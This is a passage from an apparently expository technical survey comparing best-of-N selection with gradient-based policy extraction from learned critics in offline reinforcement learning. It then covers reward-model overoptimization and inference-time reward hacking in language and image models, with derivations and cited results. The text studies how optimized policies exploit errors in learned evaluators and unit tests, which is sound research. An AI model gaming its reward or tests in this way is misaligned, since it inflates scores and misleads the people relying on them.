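Selection uses only the critic's ranking of the candidates. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying any increasing function to the critic's values, such as doubling them all, leaves the choice unchanged. Like the cross-entropy method, selection doesn't use the critic's slope, so it works even when actions are text commands and there is no slope to follow. But the program has to generate and score $N$ actions at every step, and it can't choose an action better than its best candidate.

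That limit is useful when the critic is wrong over a wide range of actions. Suppose the true value is $1-a^2$, as before, and the critic adds an error of $3a$. The critic's value rises up to the edge of the action range, so gradient ascent ends at an action of 1, where the true value is 0. Selection takes the largest action drawn from the cloned policy. If the draws follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the action chosen from 16 candidates averages 0.35, and its true value averages 0.86. With 1,000 candidates, the average true value falls to 0.57. An error of $30a$ would lead to the same choices.

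The same limit lowers performance when the data are poor. Suppose the cloned policy's actions have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The bumpy critic from the one-state example is accurate for negative actions, so gradient ascent moves to the true optimum at 0. The best of 16 candidates has an average true value of only 0.61, and the best of 1,000 averages only 0.77.

### How far selection moves the policy

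The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how much selection changes the cloned policy's distribution of actions. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is after selection than under the cloned policy, averaged over the selected actions.

Let $u$ be the share of the cloned policy's actions that the critic scores below a given action. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an action with rank $u$. The divergence is therefore

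$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The divergence is about 0.2 for two candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. The derivation assumes that the draws are independent, that the critic stays fixed, and that no two actions tie. If there are ties and the program breaks them at random, the divergence can't exceed these values. The formula doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy, so the divergence is the same whether the critic is useless or perfect.

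*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) relies on this implicit limit when selecting actions offline. The limit only restricts distance from the cloned policy, which may itself propose actions that aren't in the data, and it only covers a single decision. Divergences add up over an episode, so even mild selection at every step can produce very different behaviour overall. For example, choosing between two candidates at each of 200 steps gives a total divergence of about 39.

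### More candidates and the false peak

The multiplying factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is at most $N$, so if the cloned policy proposes an action from some set with probability $p$, selection picks an action from that set with probability at most $Np$.

In the one-state example, the critic's score exceeds 1 only on the bump, between about 0.55 and 0.63. About 0.2% of candidates drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 land there. The critic scores any such candidate above every candidate near the true optimum, so selection picks an action on the false peak at least about 3.5% of the time with 16 candidates and 89% of the time with 1,000. The average true value of the chosen action rises from 0.96 with one candidate to 0.993 with six, then falls to 0.988 with 16 and 0.69 with 1,000 as selection exploits the critic's error more often.

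Gradient ascent can be safer than selection, even here. Gradient ascent from a single draw reaches the false peak only if the draw is above 0.471, which happens 0.9% of the time. Selection from 16 candidates reaches it more often because any of the 16 draws can land on the bump.

Policies with the same divergence can also exploit the critic to different degrees. Moving the mean of the normal policy from 0 to 0.594, without changing its spread, gives a divergence of 4.4, about the same as picking the best of 220 candidates. The shifted policy is centred on the false peak, while picking the best of 220 candidates selects that peak about 39% of the time.

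### One critic, three ways to use it

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained critics without any policy and then derived policies from each critic in three ways. The first was gradient ascent with a cloning term, as in TD3+BC. The second was to sample several actions from a cloned policy and pick the one the critic scored highest. The third was advantage-weighted regression, used in IQL, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated advantage.

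The study used eight environments with two kinds of critic each, and varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately. It included more than 15,000 runs, with eight seeds per condition. Gradient ascent scored higher than selection in 13 of the 16 settings, tied in two and scored lower in one. The table gives average scores over all data sizes for six of the settings. The SARSA critics use the next recorded action in their targets.

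| Task and critic | Weighted regression | Gradient ascent with cloning | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data (SARSA) | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data (SARSA) | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen (IQL) | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper (IQL) | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Maze, many goals (IQL) | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Maze, one goal (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |

Park and colleagues tuned the cloning weight over four values and $N$ over 1, 16 and 64, choosing the best setting for each data size. Both methods benefited from this tuning, which someone with only a dataset couldn't do. Their cloned policy was a normal distribution, which can represent only one cluster of good actions in a state.

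They also tested a single gradient step at the moment of acting, with the critic frozen:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q_w(s,a).$$

On many of eight tasks, the gradient step improved returns over both weighted regression and selection from 16 candidates. Park and colleagues attribute the gain to better actions in states the data don't cover, where a trained policy may generalize badly. But selection also uses the critic in the current state, so this explanation can't fully account for the gradient step's advantage over selection. The comparison also favoured the gradient step somewhat, because they set $\beta$ separately for each environment (from 0.0003 to 1) but kept $N$ at 16.

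Comparisons between complete algorithms are more mixed. Dong and colleagues' Value Flows paper lists results for Flow Q-Learning, which trains its actor by gradient ascent, and IFQL, which picks the best of several candidates. Flow Q-Learning succeeded more often on the scene tasks (56% against 30%) and on cube-double (29% against 14%). IFQL did better on puzzle-4x4 (25% against 17%) and on an image-based maze (87% against 38%). The two algorithms also train their critics differently, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of selection. On the harder cube tasks in SQAM's benchmark, IFQL did much worse than SQAM, which follows the critic's gradient.

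### Selection on thirty goal-reaching tasks

Lin and colleagues found that picking the best of several candidates worked much better than training an actor under the critic's guidance. They trained a flow policy to imitate the data, froze it, and trained critics separately. They compared the two methods on five tasks in each of six simulated environments. With an IQL critic, selection raised the average success rate from 47.89% to 68.49%. They also tested a transitive critic, which uses the fact that short routes combine into long ones. This second comparison tests gradient ascent more directly, because the transitive critic's original actor follows the critic's gradient.

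| Environment | Cloning | IQL, trained actor | IQL, selection | Transitive, trained actor | Transitive, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 25% | 31% | 34% | 46% | 49% |
| HumanoidMaze | 7% | 19% | 50% | 54% | 61% |
| AntSoccer | 15% | 78% | 93% | 74% | 74% |
| Cube-double | 6% | 67% | 79% | 21% | 26% |
| Scene | 31% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 78% |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 1% | 28% | 84% | 35% | 54% |

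With the transitive critic, the average rose only from about 51% to 57%, and two environments showed no gain. The puzzle accounts for nearly half of the IQL critic's average gain and more than half of the transitive critic's.

Tuning $N$ slightly inflates the scores for selection. Lin and colleagues chose $N$ separately for each task, taking whichever of six values had the highest average success over the five seeds. In the separate sweeps over $N$, a fixed value of 4 gave 77% on cube-double with the IQL critic, and a fixed value of 16 gave 78% on the puzzle. These are close to the tuned scores of 79% and 84%, so tuning explains little of the gain on those two tasks. On four of the maze tasks, the best $N$ for the IQL critic was 1, which means that ranking by the critic didn't help. With $N=1$ the program executes the cloned policy, yet on one of these tasks it scored 11% where the cloned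 policy had scored 24%, so two evaluations of the same method can differ by that much.

A contrastive method with a different critic and its original actor also beat every selection variant on the mazes, reaching 88% on AntMaze and 69% on HumanoidMaze. It did worse than selection with the IQL critic in the other four environments. Lin and colleagues didn't test selection with the contrastive critic, so the difference on the mazes could come from the critic or from the actor.

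On the puzzle, they tested whether the candidates have to come from a cloned policy. They applied selection to the actor trained with the IQL critic as well, with these success rates:

| Source of candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-trained actor | 32% | 64% | 72% | 65% | 69% | 66% |
| Cloned policy | 0% | 32% | 64% | 76% | 78% | 76% |

Most of the gain came from selection, whichever policy proposed the candidates. The cloned policy's best result was 6 points higher than the trained actor's, but the standard deviations were 8 and 11 points. Lin and colleagues interpret the trained actor's decline at larger $N$ as a sign that critic errors had distorted its proposals, but the decline is too small relative to the spread to be strong evidence of this.

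The effect of $N$ is clearer on cube-double. With the IQL critic, success rose from 5% with one candidate to 69% with two and 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. With the transitive critic, success peaked at 26% with four candidates, then fell to 11%. Picking at random from 32 candidates was no better than cloning, so the gain came from the critic's ranking. The later decline fits the bump example, in which a larger sample contains more overrated actions, but Lin and colleagues didn't measure the true values of the chosen actions.

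Selection added little time in these experiments. The program generated and scored the candidates in parallel, and a decision took about 0.5 milliseconds instead of 0.3. Extra candidates would add more time if the policy were much larger.

### Do critic-trained actors leave the data?

Lin and colleagues argue that training an actor on a critic pushes it towards actions outside the data. To measure this on AntSoccer, they trained three diffusion policies from the same initial weights. The first only cloned the data, the second added a form of advantage-weighted regression, and the third added gradient ascent on the critic. They projected actions onto two dimensions and marked a reference region meant to contain 95% of the cloned policy's actions.

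The share of actions outside the region was 6.8% for cloning, 16.8% for gradient ascent and 31.3% for weighted regression. Weighted regression shifted the most, although it only gives some recorded actions more weight and doesn't follow the critic's gradient with respect to the action. An action outside the region may be unusual for the cloned policy but still present in the data. The two critic-trained actors also weighted the critic's guidance differently, and only one of the critics used layer normalization, so their order is weak evidence about the methods in general.

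Selection could leave this region just as often. If the critic always scored actions outside it higher, selection would choose one whenever at least one candidate fell outside, which has probability $1 - 0.95^N$, or 19% with four candidates, 34% with eight and 56% with 16. Lin and colleagues made the measurement without selection, so we don't know how often their selected actions were outside. Those actions would still be ones the cloned policy occasionally samples, whereas a gradient-trained actor could converge to one that the cloned policy almost never samples.

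Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of CQL's penalty on cube-double. The share of the actor's actions outside the reference region was lowest at a penalty weight of 2, but the success rate was highest at 10. Weights above 10 lowered success without bringing the actor closer to the data. They see this as a conflict between choosing high-valued actions and staying near the data, and suggest that a very strong penalty makes the critic worse at distinguishing between actions. Distance from the cloned policy is also a poor measure of harm, since the actor trained with a weight of 10 left the region more often than the one trained with a weight of 2 but succeeded more often.

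### Collecting new data in batches

Selection also did well when robots collected new data between rounds of training. Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, started from a few demonstrations of six simulated manipulation tasks. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, a frozen policy attempted the task 200 times, and then the policy and an IQL critic trained on all the data so far. One version selected among 64 proposals from a diffusion policy, and the other used advantage-weighted regression to train its policy.

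Weighted regression started out better on nearly every task but didn't improve on any, and selection ended well ahead. Dong and colleagues suggest that a policy shaped by the critic adapts badly when new data change the distribution of actions. Selection may also benefit from corrective feedback, because the robot executes the overrated actions that selection picks. Weighted regression also gets feedback on the actions it executes, so feedback would explain the difference only if selection tries more overrated actions.

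Selection with a normal distribution as the policy beat weighted regression with the same kind of policy but did considerably worse than selection with the diffusion policy.

In one test, a real robot arm had to hang a roll of tape on a hook. After five demonstrations and three rounds of 30 attempts, the full method had improved the success rate by 30% over the initial policy. A baseline trained its critic on 90 attempts but kept drawing proposals from a policy trained only on the five demonstrations. It performed worst of all the methods, so training the critic on more data didn't make up for poor proposals.

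### Training a policy on the selected actions

Selection can also take place during training, so that the finished policy has to propose only one action. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digi-Q* to train a model that operates an Android phone by looking at the screen and outputting commands, such as a click at given coordinates. For each recorded state, a cloned policy proposes 16 commands, and the new policy learns to imitate the one the critic scores highest, if that score is above the average for that state.

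Researchers also trained the policy in two other ways with the same critic and tested all three methods on web shopping tasks. REINFORCE makes sampled commands more or less likely according to the critic's values, without using the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

| Policy | Success rate | Divergence from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that collected the data | 25.0% | 0 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 19.4% | 2.84 |
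| Imitating the best of 16 | 58.0% | 3.28 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5% | 7.15 |

The policy trained with REINFORCE moved furthest from the data but did much worse than the one trained to imitate the best candidate. Bai and colleagues suspect that REINFORCE's updates are unstable because they push down the probability of low-valued commands. The policy trained with weighted regression moved almost as far from the data as the one trained by imitation and did worse than the original policy, so staying too close to the data doesn't fully explain its poor performance.

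Success rose steadily as $N$ increased from 1 to 16, with no decline like the one on cube-double, but it depended heavily on the critic. Training the critic on measured returns instead of by temporal differences lowered success from 58.0% to 37.5%. Building the critic on an unmodified vision-language model, which responded too weakly to the command, lowered it to 31.9%.

### Why the results differ

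The results of Park and colleagues for gradient ascent conflict with the comparisons by Lin and colleagues, but not with the robotics study or Digi-Q, neither of which includes gradient ascent through the action. Those two studies compare selection with weighted regression, and Park and colleagues also found that selection beat weighted regression in nine of 16 settings.

Training the actor and critic together is one possible reason, because the actor can then feed errors back into the critic's targets, while a frozen cloned policy can't. Park and colleagues removed this feedback by training their critics without a policy, which should help gradient ascent. But an IQL critic never has this feedback, since it learns only from recorded actions. The feedback therefore can't explain the rise from 47.89% to 68.49%, and the trained actor in that comparison must have made worse use of the critic.

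The quality and coverage of the data fit the pattern better. Gradient ascent had its largest advantage on the walker and cheetah datasets, which came from policies that explored without trying to do the task. A policy cloned from such data rarely proposes a good action, as in the example with proposals around −0.8. The data also cover many actions, so the critic's slope may be reliable over a wide range. When the data contain good actions but cover only a narrow range, selection can pick out the good ones without relying on the critic outside that range.

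The type of cloned policy also matters. Suppose a seven-joint arm has two good actions that lie on opposite sides of their midpoint in every joint. A flow or diffusion policy can propose either one. A normal distribution centred on the midpoint, with independent joints, puts all seven joints on the same good action's side in only one draw out of 64, so 16 candidates have a 22% chance of including such a draw. Lin and colleagues used flow policies, and Park and colleagues used normal distributions. The robotics study tested this difference directly and found a large effect.

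Selection may also have been at a disadvantage in the 2024 study because Park and colleagues tried only 1, 16 and 64 for $N$. With the IQL critic, Lin and colleagues found that 2, 4 or 8 worked best on 19 of their 30 tasks. On cube-double, raising $N$ from 4 to 16 lowered the success rate by eight points. A finer search over $N$ might therefore have narrowed the gap, although an eight-point loss wouldn't account for the scores of 193 and 125 on the exploratory walker data.

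## What optimizing learned reward models shows about the same problem

Critics and reward models are both learned proxies, which are trained models whose scores an algorithm optimizes in place of the quantity that matters. Developers of chatbots and image generators train reward models to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Optimizing a reward model can fail in much the same way as optimizing a critic, and researchers have tracked that failure over a wide range of optimization strengths.

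An early case comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, and the reward model $r$ learned from their choices by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{other}})\big),$$

where $x$ is the post, the $y$'s are the two summaries, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability.

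They then trained summarizing policies to earn high scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). They varied the strength of a penalty that kept each policy near the model it started from. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimization, the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted that they would keep improving, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. This pattern, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the true score falls, is called overoptimization.

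### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization precisely takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

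Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold score at the start to zero. These curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the later results with up to 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

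Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \quad \text{and} \quad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \quad \text{and} \quad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is where the maximum lies, not how high it is.)

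With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 candidates. It returns to zero at $d = 4$, which would take 24 million candidates. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, also invented, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when $d = 4.5$, a divergence of 20, and returns to zero only at a divergence of about 148.

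The example follows the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning needed more divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize the proxy. Best-of-n picks among responses the starting policy already produces, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning changes the policy again at every step, and some of that change may have nothing to do with the reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized.

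Larger proxies overoptimized less. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 would raise the peak from 0.90 to 1.55. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence had the same effect as stopping early. It limited the divergence but didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

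Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. Missing data can produce a false peak in a critic in the same way. Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, picking high scores selects for both in proportion to their variances, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

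One test question was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidates, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model has errors too, so measuring how far the proxies depart from it doesn't establish how far they depart from people.

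### When more candidates make the answer worse

Best-of-n doesn't have to overoptimize. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy with a constant error still ranks responses perfectly, so extra candidates do no harm. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what causes a decline, using the curve of responses' average true quality against the rank of their proxy scores. With $n$ candidates, selection depends mostly on the top $1/n$ of this curve, so quality can fall with larger $n$ only if the curve turns down somewhere.

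Whether true quality eventually falls as selection gets stronger depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of all responses are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the score is the quality plus an error. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 2 has an 82% probability of being good, and one that scores 5 has a 99% probability. If the errors instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces huge errors far more often, the probability is 75% at a score of 2, 68% at 5 and 55% at 20. An extreme score is then mostly the result of an extreme error, and with enough candidates, picking the highest score is no better than picking at random. Even with normal errors, selection can do worse than random if the errors tend to be larger for bad responses.

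Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. This is too strong, as a counterexample shows. Suppose responses are good only if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance that the selected response is good is 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 45 and 0.99 with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold, which is that quality changes direction no more often as $n$ grows than the rank curve does.

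Declines in response quality were rare in a test of 13 public reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average, and all six were on the same programming task. With one reward model, correctness peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, any selection made the results worse. Because the test used only 32 responses per prompt, it can't detect a decline that starts beyond 32.

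Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 candidate responses from a small language model and found that performance declined on all three of their benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Their remedy resembles a pessimistic critic. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract its prediction error from the score. This error tends to be large on unusual responses.

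With this penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. But selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, gave 80.3% and 22.1%. Much of the benefit may have come from choosing typical responses, and the reward model seems to have lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks.

### Several reward models at once

TD3 uses the lower of two critics' values. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests the same idea with five reward models, combining their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It repeats the gold-model experiment with open models, and in some runs flips 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

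Neither taking the minimum of the reward models' scores nor penalizing their variance led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates. Taking the mean did when the labels were noisy, since one model that greatly overrates a response can still raise the average. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty on divergence. With a single reward model, preventing it required a divergence penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

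The five reward models learned from the same data and started from the same pretrained network, so they can share errors that no combination of their scores will reveal. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Gui and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. These ensembles still did far better than the 20 critics trained offline on Hopper, whose lowest estimate was thousands too high. The settings are very different, but a critic ensemble's errors also feed back into its own training targets.

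### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. If it ranks every pair correctly, best-of-n always returns the truly best candidate, so no other reward model can do better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that another reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one in policy-gradient training, which depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

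Suppose a policy stores one number for each response and converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the number for response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. With two equally likely responses that score 1 and 0, the gradient for the better one is 0.25. If they score 0.501 and 0.499, the ranking is the same but the gradient is 0.0005. A larger learning rate would fix this particular case. It is less help if the reward model uses most of its range to separate responses that the policy hardly ever produces.

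Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance across the policy's own responses. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. A very inaccurate reward model can raise the expected reward faster than a more accurate one if it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

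In their main experiment, another large reward model served as the ground truth. They compressed its scores to make a version that kept every ranking but had a variance of only 0.11, on a common scale. Policies trained on this version improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate proxies. One of those proxies ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a proxy could work better than training on the ground truth.

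This result concerns speed. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy still matters for overoptimization. The counterpart in DDPG is a critic that ranks all actions correctly but whose values barely change around the actor's current action. The actor can't exploit such a critic, but it also learns little from it.

### Backpropagating through the reward model

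Image generators refine noise into a picture over many steps, much as diffusion and flow policies produce an action. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how developers can use a reward model to select among finished images, steer each refinement step, or train the generator. Because an image consists of continuous numbers, developers can differentiate the reward model's score with respect to the image. To train the generator, they use the negative of the score as the loss and backpropagate through the reward model into the generator. This is DDPG's actor update with a frozen reward model in place of the critic.

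Backpropagating through every step of image generation takes too much memory, and the gradient can grow or shrink exponentially on the way back, according to *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method generates the image without gradients, then recomputes only a few of the steps with gradients. An older method, ReFL, backpropagates through the last step alone (*ImageReFL*, 2025).

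In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) used several methods to train the image generator FLUX against the same reward model. People then rated images for 500 prompts. The table gives the reward model's score and the share of images that people rated excellent.

| Method | Reward-model score | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
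|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The first four methods listed after the untrained model all raised the score but produced images that people liked less, though the drop for DRaFT-LV is small enough to be chance. Biases in the reward models help explain this pattern. Shen and colleagues report that one popular reward model gives higher scores to reddish images, another to purple ones and a third to overexposed ones. DanceGRPO is the most informative row for the comparison with critics because it shows the same pattern as ReFL, even though it uses policy gradients and never differentiates the reward model.

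SRPO, their own method, scores each image under two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted quality added and one with an unwanted quality added, and trains on the difference between the scores. Any bias that affects both scores equally, such as a bias toward red, cancels out. SRPO is built on Direct-Align, which did no better than the other methods, so most of the improvement probably comes from taking the difference.

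### How far the parallel with critics goes

Language-model training usually needs only a number from the reward model. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big],$$

which contains no derivative of $r$ with respect to the response. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, build on this identity to train models for best-of-n use. A reward model with accurate values but wrong slopes, the equivalent of the rippled critic, would therefore do no harm here. The policy also learns only from responses it has actually produced, whereas DDPG's actor can follow a slope to an action that no policy has ever tried. Overoptimization happens anyway, because each update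 makes overrated responses more common and the next batch contains more of them. Wrong slopes are an extra way for a critic to mislead its actor, and exploitation doesn't depend on them.

The reward model also never trains on its own predictions. Its labels come from people or from a gold model, and it usually stays frozen while the policy trains. If it overrates a response by 0.05, the error stays at 0.05, whereas in the simple model of critic bias, an upward bias of 0.05 at every backup accumulates to an error of 5. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy, and errors in that network can distort the updates, but the policy isn't trained to maximize the value network's output. Newer algorithms such as GRPO have no value network.

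The falling gold scores therefore show that a policy can exploit a learned evaluator without a feedback loop between them. Results from the passive Atari agents trained on measured returns also suggested this.

Errors in a reward model are harder to correct than errors in a critic. An actor that tries an overrated action online produces new data for the critic, but a language model that writes an overrated answer produces no new data for the reward model, which stays the same however often the language model repeats that kind of answer.

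New labels can fix this, and the fitted curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much they are worth. Suppose developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

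In the numerical example, four rounds instead of one would raise the score at $d = 4.5$ from 0.90 to about 2.1. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it must fail for large $k$ because it implies that the score grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

Human labels are expensive, but each one covers a whole response. A critic can be corrected without human labeling because it learns from rewards, though the reward may be only a small part of its training target. For some language tasks, such as programming problems, developers can cheaply evaluate every answer as a whole by running unit tests and using the result as the reward. The policy then has no learned evaluator to exploit, though it can still exploit whatever the tests fail to check.
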